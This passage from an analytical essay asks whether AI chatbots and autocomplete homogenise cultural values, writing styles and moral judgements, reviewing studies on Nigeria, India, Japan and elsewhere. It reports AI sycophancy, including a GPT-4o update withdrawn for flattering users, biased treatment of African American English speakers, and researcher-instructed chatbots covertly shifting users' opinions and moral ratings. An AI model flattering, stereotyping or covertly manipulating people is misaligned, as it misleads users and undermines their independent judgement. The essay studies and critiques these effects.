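*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* is closer to the Lagos case because it tested advice. In one of its ten dilemmas, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad and ageing parents who need support at home. The study put each dilemma to Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini in English or the user's language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models then rated every reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

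On average, the replies were 0.76 points more individualist than survey data suggested local people were. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country where the advice was more group-minded than the survey data suggested, by 0.43 points.

The survey benchmark has serious problems, however. The audit measures attitudes to divorce with question 45 of the World Values Survey, which asks about respect for authority. The divorce question is number 185. The questions it uses for authority and women's careers come from a set about trust in institutions. It also gives Japan the maximum score of 5 on two questions, which, on the scale the audit describes, would require every Japanese respondent to have chosen the most extreme answer. Nigerians' answers to other survey questions make the direction of the Nigerian result plausible, but its size and the Japanese exception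 are unreliable.

The ratings of the replies are more informative, and they don't depend on this benchmark. When the prompt was in English and named no country, the average rating was 4.2. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered it to 3.8. For Indians writing in English it fell to about 3.1, and for Germans it rose to 4.4. Advice to an Indian and advice to a German differed by more than a point on a five-point scale, so users were far from all getting the same advice.

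The raters knew which country each user came from, which might have influenced their ratings. The design happens to include a small check on this. The models answered the same English prompts, with no country named, once for the United States and once for Nigeria. The ratings were 4.23 and 4.17, so knowing the country evidently made little difference in that case.

Even after adjusting, the models kept some of their default emphasis on personal autonomy. Both raters also scored how strong this emphasis was in each reply, but only one rater's scores varied enough to be useful. Those scores averaged about 4.6 out of 5. A model might therefore suggest that the eldest child arrange care with the siblings and consult an uncle, but still present the move abroad as that child's own decision.

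The prompt's language affected the advice less than the country did, and its effect varied by model. Writing in the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, by about 0.14 points each, and had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's.

The audit didn't measure what users wanted. A woman in Lagos may consult a chatbot because her aunts have already told her what an elder sister should do, and an answer matched to average Nigerian opinion would add nothing to their advice.

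### Hints, memory and agreement

Most people who ask for advice don't begin by stating their nationality, but they often reveal it. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models comments from Reddit and asked them to guess the writers' location, income, sex and other details. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. A mention of naira, for example, might be enough for a model to guess that a user lives in Lagos.

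Models can also respond to such hints without mentioning them. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave several models the same content in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in imaginary trials, although nothing in the text mentioned race. So a model may detect someone's background and treat them worse because of it. Neither study measured whether advice moved towards the values of the user's own society.

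A chatbot with a memory feature can carry such details from one conversation to the next. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, and in April 2025 it let the chatbot draw on a user's past conversations more generally. In principle, this allows a model to adapt to a person, not just a country. If the woman in Lagos has complained about relatives who treat her salary as family property, the model can take that into account instead of answering as if she thought like the average Nigerian.

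A model may also simply agree with the user, a habit researchers call *sycophancy*. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models short biographies of imaginary users, including their opinions, and then asked the models about the same issues. On questions about philosophy and about language research, the largest model's answer matched the user's view more than 90 per cent of the time. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found the habit in five commercial assistants. They also found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one, so tuning on ratings may encourage sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' immediate feedback.

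Sycophancy makes models less accurate, but in one respect it protects differences between societies, because a model that simply repeats users' opinions gives them no reason to change those opinions.

Agreement may not work this neatly in practice, for two reasons. People often ask for advice because they haven't made up their minds, which leaves the chatbot little to agree with. A chatbot also usually gets only one side of a dispute. The wife with the school fees and her husband, asking separately, may each get support for their own view, whereas an elder who heard both might have pressed them to compromise. Supporting whoever is asking puts the individual's view ahead of the household's, even if the model never expresses an individualist opinion.

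### One typical citizen

When a model does adapt to a country, it may rely on stereotypes. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Gemini described a Dutch person's ideal job as organising bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories, with an occasional stop for a craft beer. Meta's Llama, when told to answer as a Russian, began several answers with "Comrade".

These touches can hide how little else has changed. The same researchers found that when models answered in English as an Indian person, the subjects they rated high and low matched Germans' ratings more closely than Indians'. The average correlation with Indians' answers was 0.20, while the correlation with Germans' answers was 0.67.

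A more accurate picture of the average citizen can cause a different problem. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, gave six small open-weight models descriptions of real survey respondents from 14 countries, including their region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. The models answered 31 questions as each of these people. The researchers then compared pairs of people from different countries. On a question with ordered answers, the difference between two people's answers is:

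difference = number of steps apart / (number of options − 1)

On a question with four options, "very important" and "rather important" are one step apart, which gives a difference of 0.33. If a question's options have no order, any two different answers have a difference of 1. The measure of variety is the average difference over all the pairs, multiplied by 100.

Real respondents scored 37.9 for variety, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2, so even before tuning, the models made people from different countries too similar. Zhang and colleagues then tuned the models on other respondents' answers to the same survey, a common way to improve a model's cultural fit. All six models then matched real answers more closely, but variety fell below 11.

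For example, 54 per cent of the real respondents said they trusted people of another nationality somewhat, while nearly all the tuned models answered "do not trust very much" for every respondent. That answer is wrong for most people but seldom far from the one they gave, so it scores fairly well on average.

Because every pair in this measure spans two countries, the score shows that tuning made a Nigerian and a Uruguayan sound alike. Pothugunta and Lalor found that models agree on religion more than a country's people do, which is more direct evidence of flattening within a country. The match also gets worse for some people when the average improves. For one Nigerian profile, tuning lowered the match in every model family, including a drop from about 52 to 38 out of 100 in Alibaba's Qwen models.

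These models were small, with four to nine billion parameters, and larger ones may keep more variety. But the result shows that a single score for cultural fit can be misleading. A developer could report that its model's answers had moved closer to those Nigerians give, when the model had only learned to give everyone the same safe answer.

### A country as it used to be

A model's picture of a country can also be out of date. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* compared the models' estimates with four rounds of the World Values Survey, covering 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023. When the prompt named a country but no year, Claude Opus 4.8's estimate was closest to a survey that was on average 7.0 years older than the country's latest one. The lag was 6.0 years for GPT-5.5 and about 4.5 years for the Google and Alibaba models. The latest surveys are several years old themselves,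 so someone who asks in 2026 may get advice suited to the country as it was a decade ago. These figures are rough because the survey rounds are several years apart and each estimate can be matched to only one of them.

Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt made almost no difference. The models also underestimated how much societies had changed. In ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, they reproduced between 45 and 68 per cent of the change. In six countries that had reversed direction, they mostly missed the reversal or greatly understated it.

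A chatbot built in California could slow social change in Nigeria if its picture of the country's values is outdated. Three of the four models did place countries slightly too close to the traditional end of the map, as an outdated picture would, but three also placed them too far towards tolerance and personal choice.

Four of the five countries that the models placed least accurately were Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. This partly supports the advice audit's explanation for its Japanese result, that English-language writing preserves an older image of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded. It doesn't fix the problems with the audit's figure, but Japanese users may well get advice better suited to an older generation.

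### Features that accept no instructions

All these forms of adaptation require the user to supply a cue, and the autocomplete in an email program usually has no place for one. It suggests the next few words based on the draft and sometimes the user's earlier messages. Somebody writing to her mother-in-law in Kano can't tell it to follow northern Nigerian manners. The ready-made replies under a message and many automatic summaries have the same limitation.

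Features that suggest phrases as people write are the most like broadcasting, because they offer people in very different societies much the same suggestions, although they respond to the user's text and some learn the user's favourite phrases. Users also don't experience a suggested phrase as advice, so they have less reason to ask whose idea it was.

Many chatbot users could describe their family and country in detail, but they would first have to suspect that the default answer leans towards another society's assumptions. People who already know this probably need the adjustment least.

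### Whether a fitted answer persuades better

Adaptation might also strengthen foreign influence. Viewers of *Dallas* could resist a message they knew was American. A reply in Hausa that mentions naira and a respected uncle doesn't look foreign, even if it recommends what a Californian would do. Artz made a similar argument about consumerist messages in local television, as did Murru and Selva about stereotyped variety.

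The earlier formula shows what this would require. Suppose people move a tenth of the way towards an answer that makes no adjustment to them, and two-tenths of the way towards one that sounds local. If the local-sounding answer covers a tenth of the distance from the default to the user's society, it shrinks a gap of 4 between two societies to about 3.3, while the unadjusted answer shrinks it to 3.6. On these invented numbers, a little adaptation reduces diversity more than no adaptation does, and the local-sounding answer would have to cover half the distance to shrink the gap no more than the unadjusted one.

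It is uncertain whether tailoring makes a message much more persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) showed 8,587 people political messages written by GPT-4 and found that those tailored to the reader's background persuaded no better than untailored ones. In live debates, however, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had a few personal details about the other person, but not clearly so without them. Both experiments dealt with political opinions, not family duty, and neither tested whether a message from abroad is more persuasive when adapted to the local culture.

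Hiding the source may matter less than the *Dallas* research implies. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans a policy message. They told some that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. Most people believed the label, but it didn't noticeably change how much the message persuaded them. These experiments can't rule out that a label saying "American" would have a stronger effect on a reader in Lagos.

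To disguise a model's default priorities, adaptation also has to be good enough to go unnoticed. A Dutch user who gets windmills and tulips, or a Russian whom the chatbot calls "Comrade", will recognize an outsider's stereotype at once. The risk is greater on subjects where a model gets the local details right but keeps its default priorities, because the user then has nothing obvious to object to.

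## Effects on how people write and speak

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) studied how people write with autocomplete, which adjusts less to its users than a chatbot does. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each person wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 randomly chosen Indians and 29 randomly chosen Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key. The others wrote without suggestions.

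On average, suggestions supplied 53 per cent of the Indians' text and 42 per cent of the Americans'. People had good reason to accept them, because they saved time. Indians with suggestions took 180 seconds per piece, compared with 278 for those without, and Americans took 161, compared with 232. Agarwal and colleagues report larger productivity gains for Americans, which is true only of the gain per accepted suggestion.

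To see whether Indians' and Americans' writing became more alike, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between every Indian and every American piece on the same topic. They also trained a classifier to predict each writer's nationality from the text.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American pieces | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Classifier's accuracy, all four tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
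| Classifier's accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The most striking result is for emails. At 60 per cent accuracy, the classifier would get about 39 of the 65 assisted emails right, compared with 36 if it guessed "Indian" every time. A request for leave doesn't mention dishes or festivals that would identify the writer's culture, so the suggestions seem to have changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. With suggestions, Indians' vocabulary also became as varied as Americans'. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because errors fell significantly only in the Americans' pieces.

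### Diwali and biryani

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the change with pairs of essays by Indians. One person who wrote about Diwali without AI suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who had AI suggestions, wrote about lights, sweets, gifts, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth", much of which would also fit Christmas. An unassisted essay on biryani, a spiced rice dish, described cooking it in the Malabar style with nutmeg and serving it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. The assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices" and aromatic rice in terms that a restaurant menu abroad might use.

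The contrast is real, but different people wrote the two essays in each pair, so the pairs don't show the same essay before and after AI assistance. The assisted essays also kept more local detail than Agarwal and colleagues' commentary implies. The Diwali writer mentioned clay lamps, fireworks and cleaning the house to welcome prosperity, and the biryani writer mentioned the Hyderabadi version.

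The evidence that suggestions changed people's choice of subject is weaker still. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and always Christmas for festivals. Three Indians chose sushi with suggestions, and none did without them. Three of the 24 unassisted Indians chose Christmas, as did five of the 36 assisted ones, almost the same share. An Indian public figure was the choice of 54 per cent of the unassisted group and 44 per cent of the assisted group. Groups this small could easily differ that much by chance, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. It is at least as notable that 31 of the 36 assisted Indians chose another festival despite the suggestion of Christmas.

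### How much the similarity scores prove

The similarity scores come from nearly 7,000 pairs of texts written by only 118 people. Each Indian participant who had AI assistance appears in 116 of the pairs, so one unusual writer could lower 116 scores. The statistical test treated every pair as independent, which makes the result look much more certain than it is, though the averages may still be about right.

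Writing also became more uniform among Indians and among Americans, by similar amounts. Some of the rise in similarity between the two groups would therefore have happened even if the suggestions didn't reflect any particular country's culture, because any two people who accept the same stock phrases will write more alike.

To find the direction of the change, Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted writers from each country with unassisted writers from the other. They used Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Suggestions made Indians' writing more like that of unassisted Americans (*d* = 0.22) and Americans' writing more like that of unassisted Indians (*d* = 0.12). The effect on Indians was modestly larger, but they didn't test whether the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Indians also used more of the suggested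 text, which may explain part of the difference.

### Towards America or towards a machine

With GPT-4o's suggestions, the Americans wrote more like one another and slightly more like Indians writing without suggestions. This is easier to explain if the suggestions have their own smooth, cheerful and general style, which neither group used much before. If GPT-4o simply wrote like an American, its suggestions should hardly have changed the Americans' writing.

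Such a style could still be closer to one group's writing than to the other's. Suppose that on a scale of writing style, unassisted Indians are at 3, unassisted Americans at 7 and the machine at 5.5, and that people move towards the machine in proportion to how much of its text they use. Indians using 53 per cent would move to about 4.3, and Americans using 42 per cent would move to about 6.4. The Indians would have moved about twice as far as the Americans, so it would look mainly as if Indians were becoming more American. The scale is invented, but the ratio is close to the one in the experiment.

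A better test varies the style of the machine's text. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) asked full-time employees in Japan and the United States to write three emails to a supervisor in their own language. Participants wrote the first without help. For the other two, they could click a button for a ready-made draft, which was direct for one email and indirect and apologetic for the other. The researchers counted markers such as apologies and polite request forms, which Japanese participants used more than Americans did when writing without help. The table gives the average change from the unassisted email, in markers per 100 words.

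| Draft | Japanese writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3.70 | −0.53 |
| Indirect and apologetic | +0.23 | +4.90 |

On average, between 87 and 95 per cent of the words in the final emails came from the drafts, so the emails almost inevitably took on the drafts' style, and they differed most from the writer's usual style when the draft did. Even so, the experiment shows that the influence doesn't depend on the text being Western, since the apologetic draft made Americans apologise. Both groups kept most of the same text, so either draft would tend to make Japanese and American emails more alike, as the earlier formula predicts.

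The shifts are probably smaller in ordinary offices, because Sakai and colleagues deliberately chose the drafts with the greatest contrast in style. In the drafts they wrote for the study, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini averaged 10.5 markers per 100 words when prompted in Japanese and 7.8 when prompted in English, so an employee who prompts in Japanese would get a draft at least partly suited to Japan. The analysis also leaves out the 3 per cent of Japanese and 36 per cent of American participants who didn't generate both drafts. Some of these Americans said they wanted to express themselves genuinely or didn't trust AI with delicate matters.

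Sakai and colleagues connect this difference with an international survey in which 50 per cent of Americans, but only 28 per cent of Japanese people, were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Suggestions may be more useful to Indians writing in English because it is a second language for most of them. Whatever the reason, when people whose style is far from a model's use it more than people whose style is already close, most of the convergence comes from changes in their style.

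### Millions of scientific papers

These experiments recorded what people wrote in a single session. In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) examined 5.65 million published English-language papers from 2021 to 2024, each with at least one author at an institution in a non-English-speaking country.

They used SciBERT, a small language model trained on scientific text, to turn each paper's title and abstract into an embedding. They then calculated the embedding's average similarity to those of papers by all-American teams in the same field and year. Finally, they compared papers that showed signs of AI use with papers from the same journal and year that didn't, and measured how much the difference between the two groups had changed since 2022, when most papers predated ChatGPT.

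Papers with signs of AI use became more similar to American writing, by 0.15 per cent in 2023 and 0.4 per cent in 2024. The 2024 increase was about 0.5 per cent in engineering and technology, 0.4 per cent in the physical and life sciences, and 0.2 per cent in the social sciences. These changes are very small, and the overall change was about an eighth of a standard deviation. The average similarity was already 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left limited room for it to rise.

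To detect AI use, the researchers started with a list of 65 words and word stems that earlier studies had linked to chatbots, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "underscore". For each field, they kept only those that had become at least four times as common between 2021 and 2024. They counted a paper as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained even one of them.

This method can wrongly count a chemist who has always liked the word "intricate" as a ChatGPT user, and miss one who lets ChatGPT rewrite the whole abstract and then deletes "delve". The first kind of error is visible in the results. In 2022, papers containing the listed words were already about 0.004 closer to American writing than other papers, a difference as large as the later change. When the researchers required two listed words, the convergence was weaker and appeared only in 2024. *Have LLM-associated terms increased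 in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) also warns that a reviewer who treats such a word as proof of AI use in an individual paper will often have more than a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

The similarity measure may also be unreliable. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examines an earlier finding of Liu's from 6.06 million Reddit comments, which had suggested that conservatives' comments grew more alike after ChatGPT's release while liberals' changed far less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81 per cent of this contrast remained, so it mostly reflected comment length. They found the same problem in 575,000 answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. After adjusting for length, they found no sign that answers on its technical sites had become more alike since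 ChatGPT's release.

One-off experiments like Agarwal and colleagues', which used texts of similar length and a commercial embedding model, are much less prone to this error. Studies that follow texts over time with models like SciBERT are the most prone to it. Filimonovic and colleagues didn't control for the length of abstracts, so the true convergence could be larger or smaller than they report.

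To check whether changes in American writing explained the convergence, the researchers also measured it against only American papers from 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and against only American papers without the listed words. The results were much the same, which counts against the idea that everybody was simply drifting towards ChatGPT's style together. But the researchers made no comparison with papers from Britain or Australia, or with older papers by Swiss or Korean scientists. Better-edited English might have moved closer to all of these, in which case "convergence on American English" would be too narrow a description.

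### A lower barrier

Filimonovic and colleagues think that the convergence may benefit many scientists. It was stronger for teams based in a single country, for countries whose languages are very different from English and for teams without a co-author in an English-speaking country. Scientists in these groups have long had to pay editors, spend time abroad or risk reviewers marking them down for their English. A Korean chemist who would publish in English anyway may want ChatGPT to make her abstract read more like an American one.

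Filimonovic and colleagues compare this to a fall in trade barriers, which would bring more competitors and more ideas into world science. They leave open whether it is "genuine inclusion" or a deeper dependence on one linguistic standard. It could be both. Schiller's definition of cultural imperialism includes people who are attracted into a system on its centre's terms, so the chemist could benefit and still fit the definition. Because she benefits, she also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to protect her from the standard.

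Researchers' use of language models is uneven. Cong and Zhu (2024), in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, analysed 627,000 papers from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before publication. They had GPT-3.5 revise older abstracts and trained detectors to tell the revisions from the originals. They estimated that by the end of 2023, authors had used GPT-3.5 to revise about 22 per cent of abstracts in computer science but only 3.5 per cent in mathematics. Junior researchers and non-native speakers used it more than others.

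Authors who used GPT began to write more like it, while non-users' writing stayed fairly stable. This suggests that the pressure Sourati and colleagues expect non-users to feel was weak in the first year. However, the detectors identified users by their GPT-like style, so part of the contrast comes from the method. Cong and Zhu also found that junior researchers began to write more like senior ones, a convergence that could happen entirely within one American university.

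It is also unclear whether the new style is better English. Cong and Zhu describe GPT's revisions as clearer and more concise, often cutting abstracts by over a quarter. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied 823,798 abstracts from 2014 to 2023 and found that after ChatGPT's release, sentences became simpler but vocabulary became more complex. Abstracts also had fewer connecting words and were harder to read. Both studies could be right, because a revision can be shorter and still use complex words. But if scientists were simply learning to write like careful native speakers, one would not expect their abstracts to become harder to read.

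### What people say aloud

An email drafted by a chatbot is weak evidence of how its sender uses language. Speech is better evidence because people in conversation have to choose their own words.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises the largest study of speech, which covered about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. "Delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies" abruptly became more common after ChatGPT's release. The researchers attributed the rise to ChatGPT after comparing it with a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT, built from a weighted mix of comparison data. However, some academics read their talks from scripts that ChatGPT may have helped write.

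*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) avoids this problem by using only unscripted conversation, from popular American podcasts about science and technology. It found a moderate rise in words that chatbots overuse, but no significant rise in "delve". Many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and the study couldn't establish the cause. The podcast speakers were also especially likely to come across AI-written text, so the results may not apply to people who seldom do.

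If ChatGPT did cause the change, speakers on American podcasts are picking up its vocabulary too, which is hard to describe as Americanisation. This kind of vocabulary also isn't confined to English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) had GPT-4.1 continue texts in each language and listed the words it used more than human writers did. These words became more common in published news, while a matched set of other words did not.

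This evidence suggests that, at least in vocabulary, people are picking up a style particular to language models rather than a purely Western one. It doesn't show that societies' languages are converging, because none of these studies measured how countries' speech differed before and after the models came into wide use, and the spread of a word isn't convergence in Han's sense.

### Words that rise and then fall

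Some words that language models use unusually often have already become less common. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in arXiv abstracts after March and April 2024, around the time researchers publicly identified them as signs of AI. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) looked for words in arXiv abstracts that rose quickly in use and then fell. Among words of style rather than topic, this pattern was much more common between 2022 and 2025 than in any of the eight earlier periods studied.

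One explanation is that writers noticed the words and started to avoid them, as Han predicted. Another is that newer models use them less. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction, argues for the second explanation. Of 17 typical AI words, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, but by 2026 seven of those 11 were rarer than before ChatGPT. The study argues that if writers were avoiding AI words, all of them should have declined.

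That argument isn't decisive, because people can deliberately avoid only the words they know are typical of AI. "Delve" became a joke, but many readers wouldn't suspect "underscore", which was still becoming more common in journal articles in 2025. Both explanations may be partly right. If writers dropped the words, they were resisting the models' style, at least where they noticed it, whereas if the models changed, writers were still following them.

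### Telling people what the model values

People might also resist a model's influence more if they knew that it favored certain values. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, in which 76 Americans and 73 Indians wrote two short pieces with suggestions from GPT-4o. Before writing, one group saw bar charts of the AI's answers to 15 World Values Survey questions, such as how important religion and family are. A second group saw the same charts after answering the questions themselves. A third saw their own answers next to the AI's, and a fourth saw no charts.

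Suggestions supplied 24 per cent of the final text among people whose charts showed only the AI's answers, compared with 36 per cent among those who saw no charts. The share was not significantly lower in the other two groups, although Gao and colleagues had expected the side-by-side comparison to work best. None of the three groups that saw charts accepted a significantly smaller share of the suggestions. So the charts seem to have led some people to write more of their own text, or to delete more of the suggestions after accepting them.

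The pieces by people who saw only the AI's answers were also less alike than those by people who saw no charts, with an average similarity of 0.46 compared with 0.53. Pieces in the other two groups were more alike than those by people who saw no charts, averaging 0.58 and 0.60. The main result is less certain than it looks because the test counted each person's two pieces as independent.

Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with values. Most of the suggestions were unrelated to the opinions in the charts, so participants can't often have been rejecting those opinions. The charts may just have reminded people that the suggestions came from a source with its own tendencies. A plain warning, such as a note that AI suggestions tend to be generic, might have worked just as well, but Gao and colleagues didn't test one.

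Among people who saw the charts, those whose answers differed more from the AI's used less of its text, especially when the differences were on social questions. This fits active-audience theory. But across the whole experiment, the AI's suggestions made up 44 per cent of the Indians' text and 18 per cent of the Americans'. An Indian whose views on family differ from the model's answers may still accept its phrases because they make an English email quicker to write.

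## Effects on what people value

Cultural imperialism theory concerns what people care about, but people can let GPT-4o finish an email without changing their minds about anything. Experiments with language models have measured several different things that could be called cultural imperialism.

The woman in Lagos whose brother needs money for his fees has opinions on issues, such as whether the government should pay for university. She also makes moral judgements, such as how wrong it would be for an elder sister to refuse to help. When she decides what to do, she weighs her own plans against her family's needs, and these value priorities can shift from day to day. Her lasting values are the ones she would still report to a World Values Survey interviewer next year. A chatbot could change her opinion about university funding without changing the rest. The theory is about lasting values,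 which are the hardest to study because an hour-long experiment can't measure them.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

The best-known early experiment tested whether a language model's writing suggestions could change people's opinion of social media (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for or against social media. Everyone then answered a survey on the subject.

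People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants' opinions changed less than their writing did. In the survey, 45 per cent of those who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. Each assistant shifted opinion by about a fifth of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.22 and 0.19).

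Few participants noticed. Even among people whose own view the assistant contradicted, only 30 per cent said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable.

GPT-3 tended to follow when a participant argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence to keep it arguing for its assigned view. An ordinary assistant would probably have given way. The researchers also chose a topic on which few people have firm views. The experiment therefore shows that a company or government could use an assistant to shift opinion, but it does not show that a model's unprompted leanings do so.

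Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in *Science Advances* in 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, they ran two experiments with more than 2,500 people, about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the position the AI's suggestions favored than people who didn't. This was true even of those who accepted none of the suggested text.

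The people who typed every word themselves had still read the suggestions, and may have been influenced by thinking about arguments that would not otherwise have occurred to them. Jakesch and colleagues had thought that people might infer their opinions from what they had just written, as psychologists have found in other settings, but these people had no borrowed sentences to infer an opinion from.

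### Whether warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also told participants about the bias, warning some before they wrote and explaining it to others afterwards. Both groups' attitudes still shifted. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Warnings have worked in at least one other setting. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports experiments on medical decisions in which an AI made biased recommendations. People who were told how often the AI was wrong followed fewer of its incorrect suggestions and picked up less of its bias than people who were told how often it was right.

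The difference may lie in the task. People who know that an AI misreads some cases can recheck a case and find the right answer, but they have nothing comparable to check when they know that it is biased about the death penalty. The value charts that Gao and colleagues showed to Indian and American writers reduced the amount of AI text in their essays, but the experiment didn't test whether the charts also kept the AI from shifting the writers' opinions. The later result on autocomplete suggests that they may not have, since people can reject an AI's words and still move towards its view.

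### Arguing about right and wrong

Two recent experiments outside the West suggest that an AI can also shift people's moral judgements, though both experiments have problems. Moral judgements might be harder to shift than opinions about social media, since people often hold them more firmly.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, ran an adapted version of a classic peer-pressure experiment with 165 people in Russia. Participants answered dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some first heard actors on a video call give the same unpopular answer one after another. Others first heard an "AI", which was really a recorded synthetic voice, give the unpopular answer either alone or with a sentence or two of moral reasoning. The researchers report that the AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the actors did, and considerably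 more than the AI that gave none.

The paper's description of its measure casts some doubt on this. It defines the score as the distance from the answers of a control group that faced no pressure, but then treats a small distance as a sign of conformity, when it should indicate independence. This may only be a mistake in the description. Even if so, participants gave each answer moments after hearing the AI's, and the study didn't check whether they still agreed with the AI the next day.

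Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether the effects of talking to a chatbot last. They recruited 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After four of the scenarios, they discussed the scenario with a chatbot for five minutes. After the other four, they chatted with it about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The chatbot ran on ByteDance's Doubao model, and everyone spoke to it in Chinese.

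The researchers had told the chatbot to change people's minds without revealing that aim. If someone rated a scenario above 5, it brought up excuses and mitigating circumstances, and if they rated it below 5, it brought up the harm done. The table shows the average ratings for people who also answered the follow-up.

| Scenarios | People | Before the chat | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
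| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chat about a neutral topic | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but high and low ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate a scenario again. Some people who rate a scenario 8 are in a bad mood or have misread it, so on average the group will rate it a little lower the next time. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. The table's results for the neutral chats don't rule it out, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel each other out.

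Teng and colleagues split the neutral-chat scenarios into those that people had first rated above 5 and those they had rated below 5. Immediately after the chats, ratings had not changed significantly in either group, but they had for the scenarios people discussed with the persuasive chatbot, which suggests that its immediate effect was real.

The two-week result is less secure. By then, ratings of the high-rated scenarios in the neutral condition had fallen too, as regression to the mean would predict, while ratings of the ones the chatbot had argued about stayed roughly the same. Teng and colleagues take this stability as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the difference between the two sets had shrunk, which doesn't fit well with their claim that the effect grew stronger. The same check for the low-rated scenarios involved only about 20 people and was inconclusive.

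Because the neutral chats were about other subjects, the results also don't show how much of the change came from the chatbot's arguments and how much from thinking about the scenario for five minutes. A better control would have been a chatbot that discussed the same scenario without trying to change the rating.

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which suggests that they didn't notice the manipulation. The same people became stricter about some scenarios and more lenient about others, depending on which way the chatbot argued. A model instructed to argue for a position can evidently move moral judgements either way, at least briefly. But the influence came from the hidden instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a model's default values affect people who use it for ordinary advice.

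### Talking through a dilemma

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied a task closer to ordinary use of language models. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from an online advice forum. In one, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma, then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

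Everyone worked alone on the first and third dilemmas. On the second, 150 people discussed the case with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help people think but not to recommend an action or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed text, assembled by the researchers from the same three models' output, that set out the considerations in the case.

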